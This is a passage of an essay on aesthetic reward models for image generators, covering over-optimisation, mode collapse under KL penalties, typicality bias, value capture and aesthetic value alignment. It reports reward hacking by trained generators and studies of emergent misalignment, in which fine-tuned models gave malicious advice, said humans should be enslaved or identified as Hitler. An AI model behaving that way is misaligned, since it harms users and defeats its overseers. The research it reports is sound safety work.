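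The example also shows that the objection doesn't apply to all objective functions. A function can include the value of the activity, as the sums above do, if it scores what a person does with a work as well as the work itself. HPSv3 and the other scorers don't attempt this. A scorer could also support the activity by picking ten films worth arguing about and leaving the argument to the viewers.

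People in the technology industry are having the same dispute, less carefully. In *Why We Like Things*, Celine Nguyen (2026) reports that industry leaders now treat taste as the skill that will keep people valuable once AI can make almost anything. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called it "a new core skill". Nguyen finds it curious that many of them expect AI to write novels and generate feature films but seem convinced that it cannot replace taste, and notes that they often don't explain what taste is. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told her that language models already incorporate judgements of taste, through the criticism in their training data and people's ratings of their responses.

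Weatherby's point supports the learning claim, since those judgements are evidence a model can learn from. It doesn't show that a model has learned them well, or that a learned score captures everything in a judgement. The executives need a better argument too, because companies mostly want taste to produce correct choices. The music producer Rick Rubin, who says he has no technical ability, told an interviewer that people pay him for his confidence in his taste, which means his clients are buying testimony. C. Thi Nguyen's argument gives Rubin a reason to keep listening for himself, but it gives his clients no reason to prefer him to a scorer that chose equally well.

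Celine Nguyen contrasts this private, competitive idea of taste with the one that prevailed in Victorian Britain. British factories made cheap goods, but French products dominated the luxury market. In 1835 the politician William Ewart urged Parliament to find ways to spread knowledge of the fine arts and the principles of design. The inquiry that followed led to publicly funded design schools and to museums such as the V&A. If the only aim had been to sell more goods abroad, a reliable scorer of designs in each factory might have worked as well. Even with such a scorer, the schools and museums would have been worth having if, as C. Thi Nguyen argues, people gain something from learning to judge for themselves.

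## What happens when a system maximises an aesthetic score

A factory that scored designs would apply the scorer to drawings its designers had already made, whereas an image generator in training keeps producing new pictures and is adjusted towards whatever scores highest. This process tests the optimisation claim, and a score can fail the test even if it predicts people's choices very well.

Suppose annotators rate pictures whose colour saturation s runs from 1 to 5, and their average rating is always 3 + s. A scorer that learns this formula makes no errors on new pictures from the same range. But if people's ratings would follow the formula only up to a saturation of 6, then fall by 2 for each further point, the scorer would predict a rating of 12 at a saturation of 9, where people would give 3. A test set drawn from the original range would not reveal this error. A generator that gets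 higher scores by raising saturation will move beyond the range that people rated, and the scorer will keep giving it higher scores.

Isolated errors cause similar problems. If a scorer overrates one odd picture in a million, a test on a few thousand pictures will probably miss it, but a long search for high scores may well find it.

### Over-optimisation

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured over-optimisation in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they optimised by generating many answers and keeping the best, the true gain was roughly

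gain = d · (a − b·d)

where d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 2 and b = 0.25, the gain reaches 4 at d = 4 and is back to zero at d = 8. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

Over-optimised pictures have a recognisable look. *NormGuard* (2026) says that training on PickScore or HPS causes over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro on HPSv2 and got vivid, over-saturated pictures. The HPSv2 score and a separate aesthetic score rose, but scores for having the right objects in the right places fell. After about 1,200 training steps, the measurements began to collapse.

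The pictures also had structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues tested whether scorers detect such faults, using 202 pairs of one clean and one flawed picture. HPSv2 scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor in 42%, and ImageReward in 68%, the highest rate among existing scorers. An extra arm therefore lowers a picture's score little or not at all if the colours are good.

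Preference training may make this worse. If a reward model relies on style, as Su and colleagues found, a generator trained on it can raise its score more by improving the style than by getting the content right.

### How a slight majority takes over

Better data could correct all of these errors. Variety can disappear even when the scorer makes no errors, because of what the training objective asks for. Developers usually reward a high score and penalise the generator for moving away from the base model, which is the generator as it was before this training:

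objective = average of r(x) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref(x) is the probability that the base model makes picture x, and π(x) is the trained model's probability. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of ln(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over the trained model's pictures, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this objective is

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

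Suppose the base model makes pictures in two styles equally often and 55% of people prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry gap between the styles is 0.20, as before. With β = 0.05, the first style becomes exp(0.20/0.05), or about 55, times as likely as the second, and makes up 98% of the output. Making only the first style would raise the average score by 0.10, but the penalty would be only 0.05 × ln 2, or 0.035, which is too weak to keep the second style common.

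| β | First style's odds against the second | First style's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

The scorer correctly reflects that 55% of people prefer the first style, and training has found the true optimum. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that mode collapse, in which a model's output shrinks to a few types, is often the correct solution to the problem developers have set. They note that with β = 0.001, a common value, a score gap of only 0.1 makes the better-scoring output more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

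Whether this matters depends on what produces the 55%. If everybody wavers between the styles, nobody loses much. If 45% of people always prefer the second style, the share of people who get the style they want rises from 50% to about 55%, but nearly all the variety disappears.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, since anything the base model can make keeps some probability. The second style does keep a probability of 1.8%, but a user who generates 20 pictures still has about a 70% chance of never seeing it.

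Some algorithms push the generator harder than the formula implies. The algorithm Liu and colleagues used divides each score by the group's standard deviation. If half the pictures in a group are in each style and nothing else affects their scores, the two styles always end up with scores of +1 and −1. A 55% majority for one style then pushes the generator as hard as a 90% majority.

Equal scores do not restore variety either. If the base model makes photographs 15 times as often as watercolours and people like both equally, the optimum keeps the ratio at 15 to 1 whatever the value of β. In practice, training may reduce variety further. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small language model equally for answering "1" or "2", and all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, in most cases "1", which the base model already favoured.

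### A preference for the typical

People's ratings may also favour whatever is already common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it with the research on processing fluency and mere exposure. They model the reward for a text as

r(x) = r_true(x) + α · ln π_ref(x)

where r_true is its real merit and α measures how much raters favour text that a base model finds likely. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated chatbot responses. Annotators had given both answers in each pair the same rating for correctness. The more likely answer still tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure likelihood.

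Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β. Suppose two poems are equally good, and the base model writes the conventional one 60% of the time and the strange one 40%. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, γ is 3, and the conventional poem's share rises to 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77%. Even a reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would produce this result, because the bias is in the ratings.

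The estimate of α may partly reflect real merit rather than bias, because the more typical of two equally correct answers can also be clearer or better organised. The ratings also concern helpfulness, so they don't show how strongly people favour conventional poems or pictures. Still, the fluency theory gives an independent reason to expect some bias towards the typical in aesthetic ratings.

### How much variety models have lost

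For images, the reports mostly describe what the loss of diversity looks like. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) shows reward-trained generators drawing nearly identical characters from very similar angles, and attributes this to scoring each picture on its own. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) treats loss of diversity and over-optimisation as the two main failures to check for when the LAION predictor is the reward. The usual measure of diversity is the average perceptual distance between pairs of generated pictures, which falls as the pictures become more alike.

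Researchers have measured text more extensively. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses per prompt from each model. They measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where responses to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2 and identical responses score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

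Different models' answers converge more in ideas than in wording. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses a scale on which 1 means that different models' answers are as similar as repeated answers from one model. The answers scored 0.905 for meaning but 0.341 on one measure of shared wording.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt are bound to look similar on such a scale. They took pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different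 ideas, a much smaller difference than the original comparison suggested.

The reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues does not show that the models are varied. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of 750 time metaphors they collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 from the original study. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how often they would do so if given the same prompt. The team tried a small pilot with crowdworkers but abandoned it because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

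It is also unclear how much of this convergence comes from maximising a reward. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested two families of language models after each stage of training. Responses were already very similar once the models had learned from examples to follow instructions, before any training on preferences or rewards. The later stages made them only slightly more similar. The researchers also fine-tuned a base model on a small dataset that included the metaphor of time as a sandwich. Instead of using that metaphor, the resulting model compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The researchers conclude that the convergence was probably latent in the base model.

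Other evidence conflicts with this. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites one study in which learning from examples preserved variety and preference training reduced it, and another that traced a model's habit of writing about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the training stage that reduces variety most differs between model families, and some models are more varied than the human writing they are meant to match. So for text, reward training is one of several causes of sameness. The calculation with two styles shows how an objective can affect variety, but not how much of the sameness in current models is due to that effect.

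### Stronger penalties and combined scores

Raising β is the simplest remedy, and in the example β = 1 keeps the styles at 55% and 45%. But it also weakens every other effect of the reward, so a single value of β cannot both remove the errors that nearly everybody dislikes and preserve the styles that people disagree about. Suppose the base model draws a hand correctly half the time and with six fingers the other half, and the correct hand scores 2 higher. With β = 0.05 the faulty hands practically disappear, but with β = 1 they remain in 12% of pictures.

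*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports problems with the penalty. Training Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore without it raised the score from 21.70 to 22.82, but expert judges thought image quality had fallen. With the penalty, the score reached only 21.84. A large penalty weight (β) stopped the generator from improving, and a small one did not prevent over-optimisation.

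Combining several scorers helps if they miss different flaws. Hong and colleagues added a detector that checks for the requested objects, and then their own scorer, ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model to check whether a picture contains anything unrealistic. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 80% of their test pairs. They compared the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark that rates pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

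| Rewards used in training | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| All three | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 |

Training the generator on HPSv2 alone improved all three of its benchmark ratings, despite the visible faults in its pictures. Adding ArtifactReward made the pictures more realistic but lowered their aesthetic rating, which may have partly rewarded the gloss that ArtifactReward penalised. None of these ratings measures variety, and adding scores together still produces a single score with a single highest-scoring image.

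### Rewards for variety

A reward can instead depend on how common an output is. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each output's reward by the model's current probability of producing it, so a style's reward falls as the style becomes more common. Training settles where each style's share is proportional to its reward before this division. In the example, using Bradley–Terry strengths as the rewards gives shares of 55% and 45%, matching the votes. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) applies a similar idea to a language model that rewrites prompts for an image generator, and reports more varied prompts and pictures that stay faithful to the original request. DiverseGRPO sorts the pictures made for one prompt into clusters and gives extra reward to the smaller clusters.

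A reward for rarity can also favour failed pictures, since these can be rare too. GX-Chen and colleagues avoid this by setting a quality threshold and adjusting the reward only above it. Every output that passes should end up equally likely. If the base model uses one style 80% of the time and another 20%, and both pass with the same score, the rarer style gets a bonus of β · ln(80/20), which is exactly enough to make the two equally likely. When β is 0.05, the bonus is about 0.07. In the earlier example, both styles would return to 50%, even though one is slightly more popular. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and a scorer that underrates harsh or blurred pictures may leave them below it.

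The results depend on how researchers measure variety. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model to answer creative questions. With the better version of their method, the model gave an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer to each question, compared with 4.01 for the base model and 3.96 after ordinary training. But variety of meaning, measured by the distance between answers, fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under both methods.

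Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues asked a model for five responses, with a probability for each, instead of one. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for example by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. The most common idea then made up about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. These methods work only if the model can still produce the alternatives after training, and they help only users who know about them.

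### Updating the scorer during training

Mao and colleagues address the problem of leaving the rated region by retraining the scorer on the generator's new pictures. They collect high-quality reference images and, during training, compare their average score with that of the generated pictures. If the generated pictures start to score higher, they take this as a sign of over-optimisation and train the scorer to rank the references higher again. In the saturation example, the scorer would soon be trained on pictures at 9 labelled as worse than the references, and would stop giving them high scores.

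Starting from PickScore, this method reached a score of 22.78, almost the same as ordinary training. But twelve experts compared the results and preferred the new method's image quality 70% of the time, so PickScore did not measure a difference that people could see. Some bias remained, because training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality compared with the original generator.

The researchers then replaced PickScore with a classifier based on DINOv2, an image-only network. They trained the classifier to distinguish reference images from generated ones, and rewarded the generator for images that the classifier took to be references. Experts preferred the resulting images to the original generator's for aesthetics 72.4% of the time. Quality and prompt-following also improved.

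The reference images came from Qwen-Image, another generator, so "better" meant more like Qwen-Image. When the researchers used anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw anime. Whoever picks the references, rather than the annotators, now determines whose taste the system learns. Mao and colleagues also report no measure of variety in their main results. Generators trained to fool a classifier have often succeeded by repeating a few convincing outputs, so the method's effect on variety needs to be tested separately.

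### Value capture

Aesthetic scores can harm the people who use them as well as the pictures. In what C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, a simple number replaces a richer value in a person's own reasoning. For example, a person buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about the number of steps, even on a day when rest would be better for them.

Nguyen accepts that people have reasons to do this, since a number is clear, makes comparison easy and means the same thing to everyone in an organisation. He objects because doing so replaces a process in which people adjust their values to fit their own lives. One of his main examples is the ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Applicants once had to work out what kind of legal education they wanted, but with a ranking, many assumed that the best choice was the highest-placed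 school that would admit them.

An aesthetic score could also cause value capture in a person who sees it, but most users of image generators never see one. If their taste moves towards glossy pictures, repeated exposure is a more likely explanation, since Cutting's lectures showed that a few extra viewings can shift preferences. Exposure changes which pictures someone likes, while value capture changes what they count as a reason for liking them. Guo and colleagues applied Nguyen's idea of value capture to image generators but did not measure any change in users.

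The evidence is better for developers and researchers, who do see the scores. Many treat an image that scores 6.5 on the LAION predictor as high-quality. A team that filters its data at 6.5 and then reports a higher average score as an improvement is using the score to measure quality both when it chooses data and when it judges results. But this doesn't establish what the team's members value. They may know that the score is crude and use it because they can't look at a billion pictures.

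Studies of writing with AI are suggestive but have the same gap. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, and another in which people who wrote essays with a language model produced less varied content. The writers may have kept their own standards and accepted the suggestions to save effort.

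A direct test would give one group of illustrators an aesthetic score for every draft over several months and then stop, while a second group received no scores. Both groups would judge unfamiliar pictures and explain their judgements. If value capture had occurred, the first group's reasons would narrow towards features that raise the score, such as sharpness and rich colour, and would stay narrow after the scoring stopped. If the illustrators had only been working to a target, their earlier reasons should return.

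## Aesthetic value as a case for value learning

Training a generator on people's choices is a small example of value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value from evidence instead of pursuing a hand-written goal. Researchers hope that value learning will help with the value alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems act on human values. They usually have moral values in mind, such as honesty and the worth of human life. Taste is a useful comparison because developers already have millions of recorded choices about pictures, and because it is not at all obvious that people would want a machine to share their taste completely.

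### Helliwell's argument against full alignment

Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that the alignment problem includes aesthetic values, and that people should not want AI to share those values fully. She explains her reasons in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#14 Alice Helliwell*. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. The value alignment problem, as researchers usually state it, covers all human values.
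2. Aesthetic values are human values.
3. AI systems could have aesthetic values that differ from people's, so there is an alignment problem in aesthetics too.
4. Some valuable art departed from the taste of its time.
5. A system that fully matched people's present taste would not make art like that.
6. Therefore, people should not want AI to be fully aligned with their aesthetic values.

A system that learns from everything people choose will pick up their taste as well as their moral values. Developers would therefore have to decide what the system should do with that taste, even if they avoided the conclusion by restricting alignment to moral values.

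Helliwell's evidence for the third step comes from computer vision. Some image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, whereas people rely more on shape. A system like that might infer from people's love of landscape paintings that they love green. It might also have a different threshold for boredom, and keep producing almost identical paintings because it treated each tiny change as new. These are guesses about future systems, but learned scores already have similar quirks. HPSv3, for example, gives higher scores to happy faces in scenes of anger.

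Her main example of art ahead of its time is Van Gogh, whose paintings people first dismissed and later admired. The example shows that departures from common taste can be valuable, but not how often they are. Most of the paintings that the public ignored in the 1880s presumably still don't deserve much attention, and people don't cite them as examples.

Helliwell thinks AI may already have contributed something new. Some generators draw extra fingers or misplace facial features, mistakes human painters don't make, and some artists working with AI try to get more of this weirdness. HPSv3++'s annotators were told to mark pictures down for such artefacts. A generator aligned with their judgements would lose the weirdness before people could come to appreciate it.

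She thinks her conclusion supports the philosopher Martin Peterson's moderate value alignment thesis. She describes it as the view that AI should align with some human values, but not with all of them all the time, and that alignment can matter even where human and machine values don't clash. Peterson's reason is that people are often poor judges of what is good for them. Most people would like more money, for example, but a system devoted to giving it to them could do a lot of harm along the way.

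Peterson proposes building such systems by describing each moral principle with typical cases, then judging a new case by the principle whose typical case it most resembles. This doesn't require a utility function, which would give every outcome a number. A similar method could decide when a picture should depart from common taste. If a passport photograph is the typical case for accuracy and an album cover is the one for surprise, a band poster is closer to the album cover, so the system could take more risks with it.

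Helliwell still wants limits. She imagines an AI that learns about restaurants where people eat in the dark to concentrate on the taste of the food, and decides to offer a similar but richer experience by permanently damaging its users' eyesight. This idea is creative but obviously harmful, so moderate alignment requires a system that departs from people's taste while keeping to their moral values. That assumes training can separate the two.

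### Whether a wish for surprise is a preference too

One reply to Helliwell is that people like to be surprised. If so, a system that surprised them would be satisfying their preferences, and her argument would show only that ratings of single pictures don't capture all their preferences.

A calculation supports this reply. Suppose someone will look at 100 more pictures, and each one in a familiar style is worth 7 to them. Pictures in a new style are worth 3 for the first five viewings, after which there is a 20% chance that the person will value them at 9. Otherwise, they go back to the familiar style. Trying the new style loses 5 × (7 − 3) = 20 over the first five viewings, and the average gain over the remaining 95 is 0.2 × 95 × (9 − 7) = 38. A system that maximised the person's total enjoyment would therefore show them five pictures they didn't like. If the chance were 10%, the average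 gain would be 19, and the system would stay with the familiar style.

The fifth step of Helliwell's argument is therefore true of a system that matches present taste, but not of one that pursues everything a person would come to enjoy. She considers a related objection, that people may have values they haven't discovered yet. She replies that a system couldn't learn about values that people are unaware of and don't act on, and says she would probably concede the point if somebody solved that problem. Her reply is a good one in practice, because nobody can infer a number like the 20% in the example from a person's present choices.

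Rewarding a system for what people later enjoy would also give it an incentive to change their taste. A generator could get people to like a new style through exposure alone, much as Cutting's lectures shifted students' preferences, so their later approval would be poor evidence that the generator had discovered a style with aesthetic value.

Some people do not want to be surprised, now or later. Helliwell could say that they should still have a Van Gogh in their lives only by claiming that the art is good whether or not they ever enjoy it. That claim is an aesthetic judgement that no fact about their preferences could establish.

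### Kitsch and difficult art

Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, approaches aesthetic alignment through the problem of finding a "ground truth", the reference answers that a learning system tries to reproduce. In object recognition the reference is a correct label, but taste has no single reference because people disagree with each other and change their minds. Bad taste is even harder to model. Many people find a photograph of an ocean sunset pleasant, but a model of taste would also have to predict who will call it kitsch, partly to set themselves apart from the people who like it.

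Arielli concludes that a system aligned with average preferences risks producing artificial kitsch. Its songs would follow the usual verse, chorus and bridge, and its novels would have linear plots and clear symbols. A system that went far beyond average taste might produce something like Arnold Schoenberg's music or James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which only a small, well-trained audience enjoys. Arielli's suggestions include a setting for complexity, much as a chess program can play below full strength, and opportunities for the public to learn to appreciate the new work.

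A weakness of the comparison with chess is that music has no equivalent of winning. A chess program's full strength is easy to measure because it wins games, even when nobody understands its moves. A random sequence of notes is harder to follow than anything by Schoenberg, so turning up the complexity could produce noise just as easily as great music. The setting would be useful only if the system could already identify which difficult music was worth the effort.

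Personalisation avoids averaging people's tastes, but Arielli warns of aesthetic echo chambers, in which people see only what suits their existing taste and have less art in common with others. Helliwell's argument also applies here, since a perfect model of one person's present taste would never show them anything that might change it.

### What a passed-over painting reveals

Even someone's present taste is hard to learn. Suppose a gallery hangs a difficult painting beside an easy one, and a visitor stops at the difficult painting on 20% of her visits and goes to the easy one on the other 80%. She may dislike the difficult painting, or she may often fail to notice it.

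Let a be the chance that she notices the difficult painting, and suppose she always goes to the easy one when she doesn't. If she chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula when she notices both, then

P(difficult) = a / (1 + exp(−(r_D − r_E)))

where r_D and r_E are her scores for the difficult and the easy painting. All three of these explanations fit her behaviour exactly:

| Chance of noticing | Chance of choosing it once noticed | Score gap, r_D − r_E | Chance of stopping at it |
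|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | −1.39 | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 25% | 80% | +1.39 | 20% |

Recording a thousand more visits would not help determine whether she dislikes the painting or hasn't noticed it. The gallery should recommend other paintings if she dislikes this one, but hang it somewhere more prominent if she hasn't noticed it.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a much more general result in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included:

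behaviour = planner(reward)

Any behaviour fits many combinations of tastes and ways of choosing. The visitor might be choosing well according to her tastes, she might have the opposite tastes and always choose what she likes least, or she might want nothing and simply follow a habit. The last two explanations are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that favouring simple explanations does not reliably exclude such cases, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour.

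The gallery could track the visitor's eyes. If she looked at the difficult painting on only a quarter of her visits, and stopped at it on most of those, inattention would seem the better explanation. But where she looks is also behaviour that the gallery has to interpret, since she might glance at the painting from across the room, dislike it and look away. If the gallery asked her instead, it would still have to assume that she knows her reasons and reports them honestly.

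These assumptions are often reasonable, and people make them about each other all the time. The theorem shows that they cannot be learned from behaviour alone, so whoever builds the system has to supply them. Developers of image scorers assume that a click shows liking, with some random error. That is reasonable for two pictures side by side on a screen, but much less so for a gallery or a crowded feed, where people never notice most of what they pass. The problem matters most for difficult work, which is easy to overlook and takes time to appreciate.

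### Systems that ask

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues have argued that a system should treat people's true reward as unknown and keep learning about it. This uncertainty gives the system a reason to ask before acting that a system certain of its reward would lack.

Suppose an illustrator's assistant can finish a drawing in a harsh or a polished style, and it estimates a 60% chance that she wants the harsh one. The right style is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 2, so choosing harsh is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average. If she loses 1 in time and irritation when asked, and she answers correctly, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. In general, if p is the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, it should ask when 8(1 − p) is greater than the loss from asking. When that loss is 1, it should ask only if p is below 87.5%.

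An assistant trained to maximise a fixed score would never ask which style to use. HPSv3 represents uncertainty about its scores, but a generator trained on it has no one to ask. An assistant that learned which drawings most people like would probably finish this drawing in the polished style, which is the wrong choice 60% of the time.

Asking works less well when the illustrator doesn't know what she wants. If her answers predict which drawing she will be happy with only 70% of the time, asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 = 6.6, which is slightly worse than guessing. Her answers are likely to be unreliable for unfamiliar styles, where showing her two rough sketches would be better than asking in words. She may also have no settled preference until she has to choose, as in Ruth Chang's hard choices. The assistant still needs a model of how her answers relate to what she wants, so uncertainty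 about the reward doesn't remove the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. But that uncertainty does make mistakes easier to correct, because the assistant keeps treating her objections as evidence.

### Standards for an illustrator's assistant

A different response is to stop treating preferences as the target. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that alignment work tends to assume that a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this general approach "preferentist" and object to it on several grounds:

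- Preferences leave out the content of values. Knowing that someone chose a drawing doesn't reveal whether they found it tender or merely neat.
- A single utility function ignores the possibility that some values have no common measure.
- Rational people need not maximise expected utility.
- Expected utility theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable in the first place.

They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. For an illustrator's assistant, the parties might include illustrators, publishers and the artists whose work it was trained on. They might agree that the assistant should follow the brief even when it requires something ugly, keep to the illustrator's style, point out faults such as lettering too small to print, and leave the final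 choice to her.

Suppose the illustrator has drawn ten cheerful picture books, and her next one is about a child whose grandmother dies. The brief specifies a bleak page. An assistant that predicts her choices from the earlier books will predict that she wants a cheerful page. A general aesthetic score could make this error worse, since Guo and colleagues found that reward models penalise unattractive pictures even when they match the request. An assistant that follows the agreed standards would draw the bleak page without new evidence about her taste.

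A learned model of taste is still needed to judge whether the page is bleak and whether it looks like her work, but the standards narrow its task, much as the checklist for infographics did. Someone also has to decide, in the standards, whether the brief or her usual style takes priority when they conflict, as they would if that style were too bright for the book.

A preferentist could also object that negotiated standards are just the combined preferences of whoever took part, so the illustrator's wishes have only been replaced by a committee's. The best answer is that the parties have to give each other reasons. An artist can object to an assistant that imitates her without permission. Her objection, which click data would not record, has force even if most users would enjoy the imitations.

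Helliwell's argument creates a harder problem for this approach. Standards agreed by the respected painters of 1870 might well have ruled out Impressionism. The parties could agree that an assistant should sometimes offer an unexpected draft alongside the one requested, which would leave room for new art without forcing it on anyone. But established artists may not want to leave that room.

### Training on unusual taste

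Moderate alignment assumes that a system can depart from popular taste and keep its other values. An experiment with language models suggests that this assumption can fail. The experiment builds on *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to broad bad behaviour like this.

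Models with emergent misalignment tended to express unpopular tastes in art and music, so Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether training a model on harmless but unpopular tastes could cause misalignment. In each training example, a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant names something most people dislike, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. Woodruff chose some of the preferences and had Claude Sonnet 4 generate more, without mentioning harmful behaviour. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original emergent misalignment study.

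The main control used popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and just as strongly, and produced much less misalignment. Woodruff also varied the length of the answers and the strength of the opinions. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the model expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The results held for a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

In a later study, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used the same setting, with eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs. They report that training on popular preferences produced no emergent misalignment. They also found that misalignment fell substantially when they added an instruction to the training examples telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant, then removed the instruction for testing. The model still expressed the unusual tastes.

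They suggest that the model infers malicious intent from the examples and shifts its whole character to match. The instruction accounts for the intent in advance, so the model has less reason to change character. A simple calculation shows how taste could be evidence of character. Suppose that 1% of the characters a model has read about are malicious, and that malicious characters are ten times as likely to praise recorder solos played out of tune. One such opinion raises the chance that the speaker is malicious to about 9%, two independent ones raise it to about 50%, and three to about 91%.

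Another experiment fits this account. The introduction to Qureshi's interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original finding, says that Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer. Together the facts pointed to Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him.

A commenter on Woodruff's post asked whether the model had become evil or had merely learned to say unpopular things, since accordion polka remixes and the flat Earth theory are both unpopular. The commenter suggested looking at opinions that are unpopular but well meant. Before fine-tuning, Claude warned against the popular advice to follow your passion when choosing a career. A model that had merely become contrary should keep giving that warning, while one that had become malicious might drop it. This would be a good test, but many people sincerely recommend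 following your passion, so the change would need to appear across several such topics.

The effect may also have little to do with taste. Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, also found misalignment in a GPT model trained on harmless answers full of toilet humour. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, repeated both experiments on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They found that 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. They treat these rates as a baseline for how unusual but harmless training can affect a model's safeguards.

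The exact rates are weak evidence because they depend on how answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues scored identical answers with different automatic judges and thresholds, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Tan and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 50 out of 100 for alignment, rather than the usual 30, so their rates aren't directly comparable with most others. The difference between popular and unpopular tastes is better evidence, because the same judge scored both.

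Newer models may be less susceptible to emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it, including insecure code and bad financial advice. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two most recent models shifted least, but the researchers suggest that their training method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it left part of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

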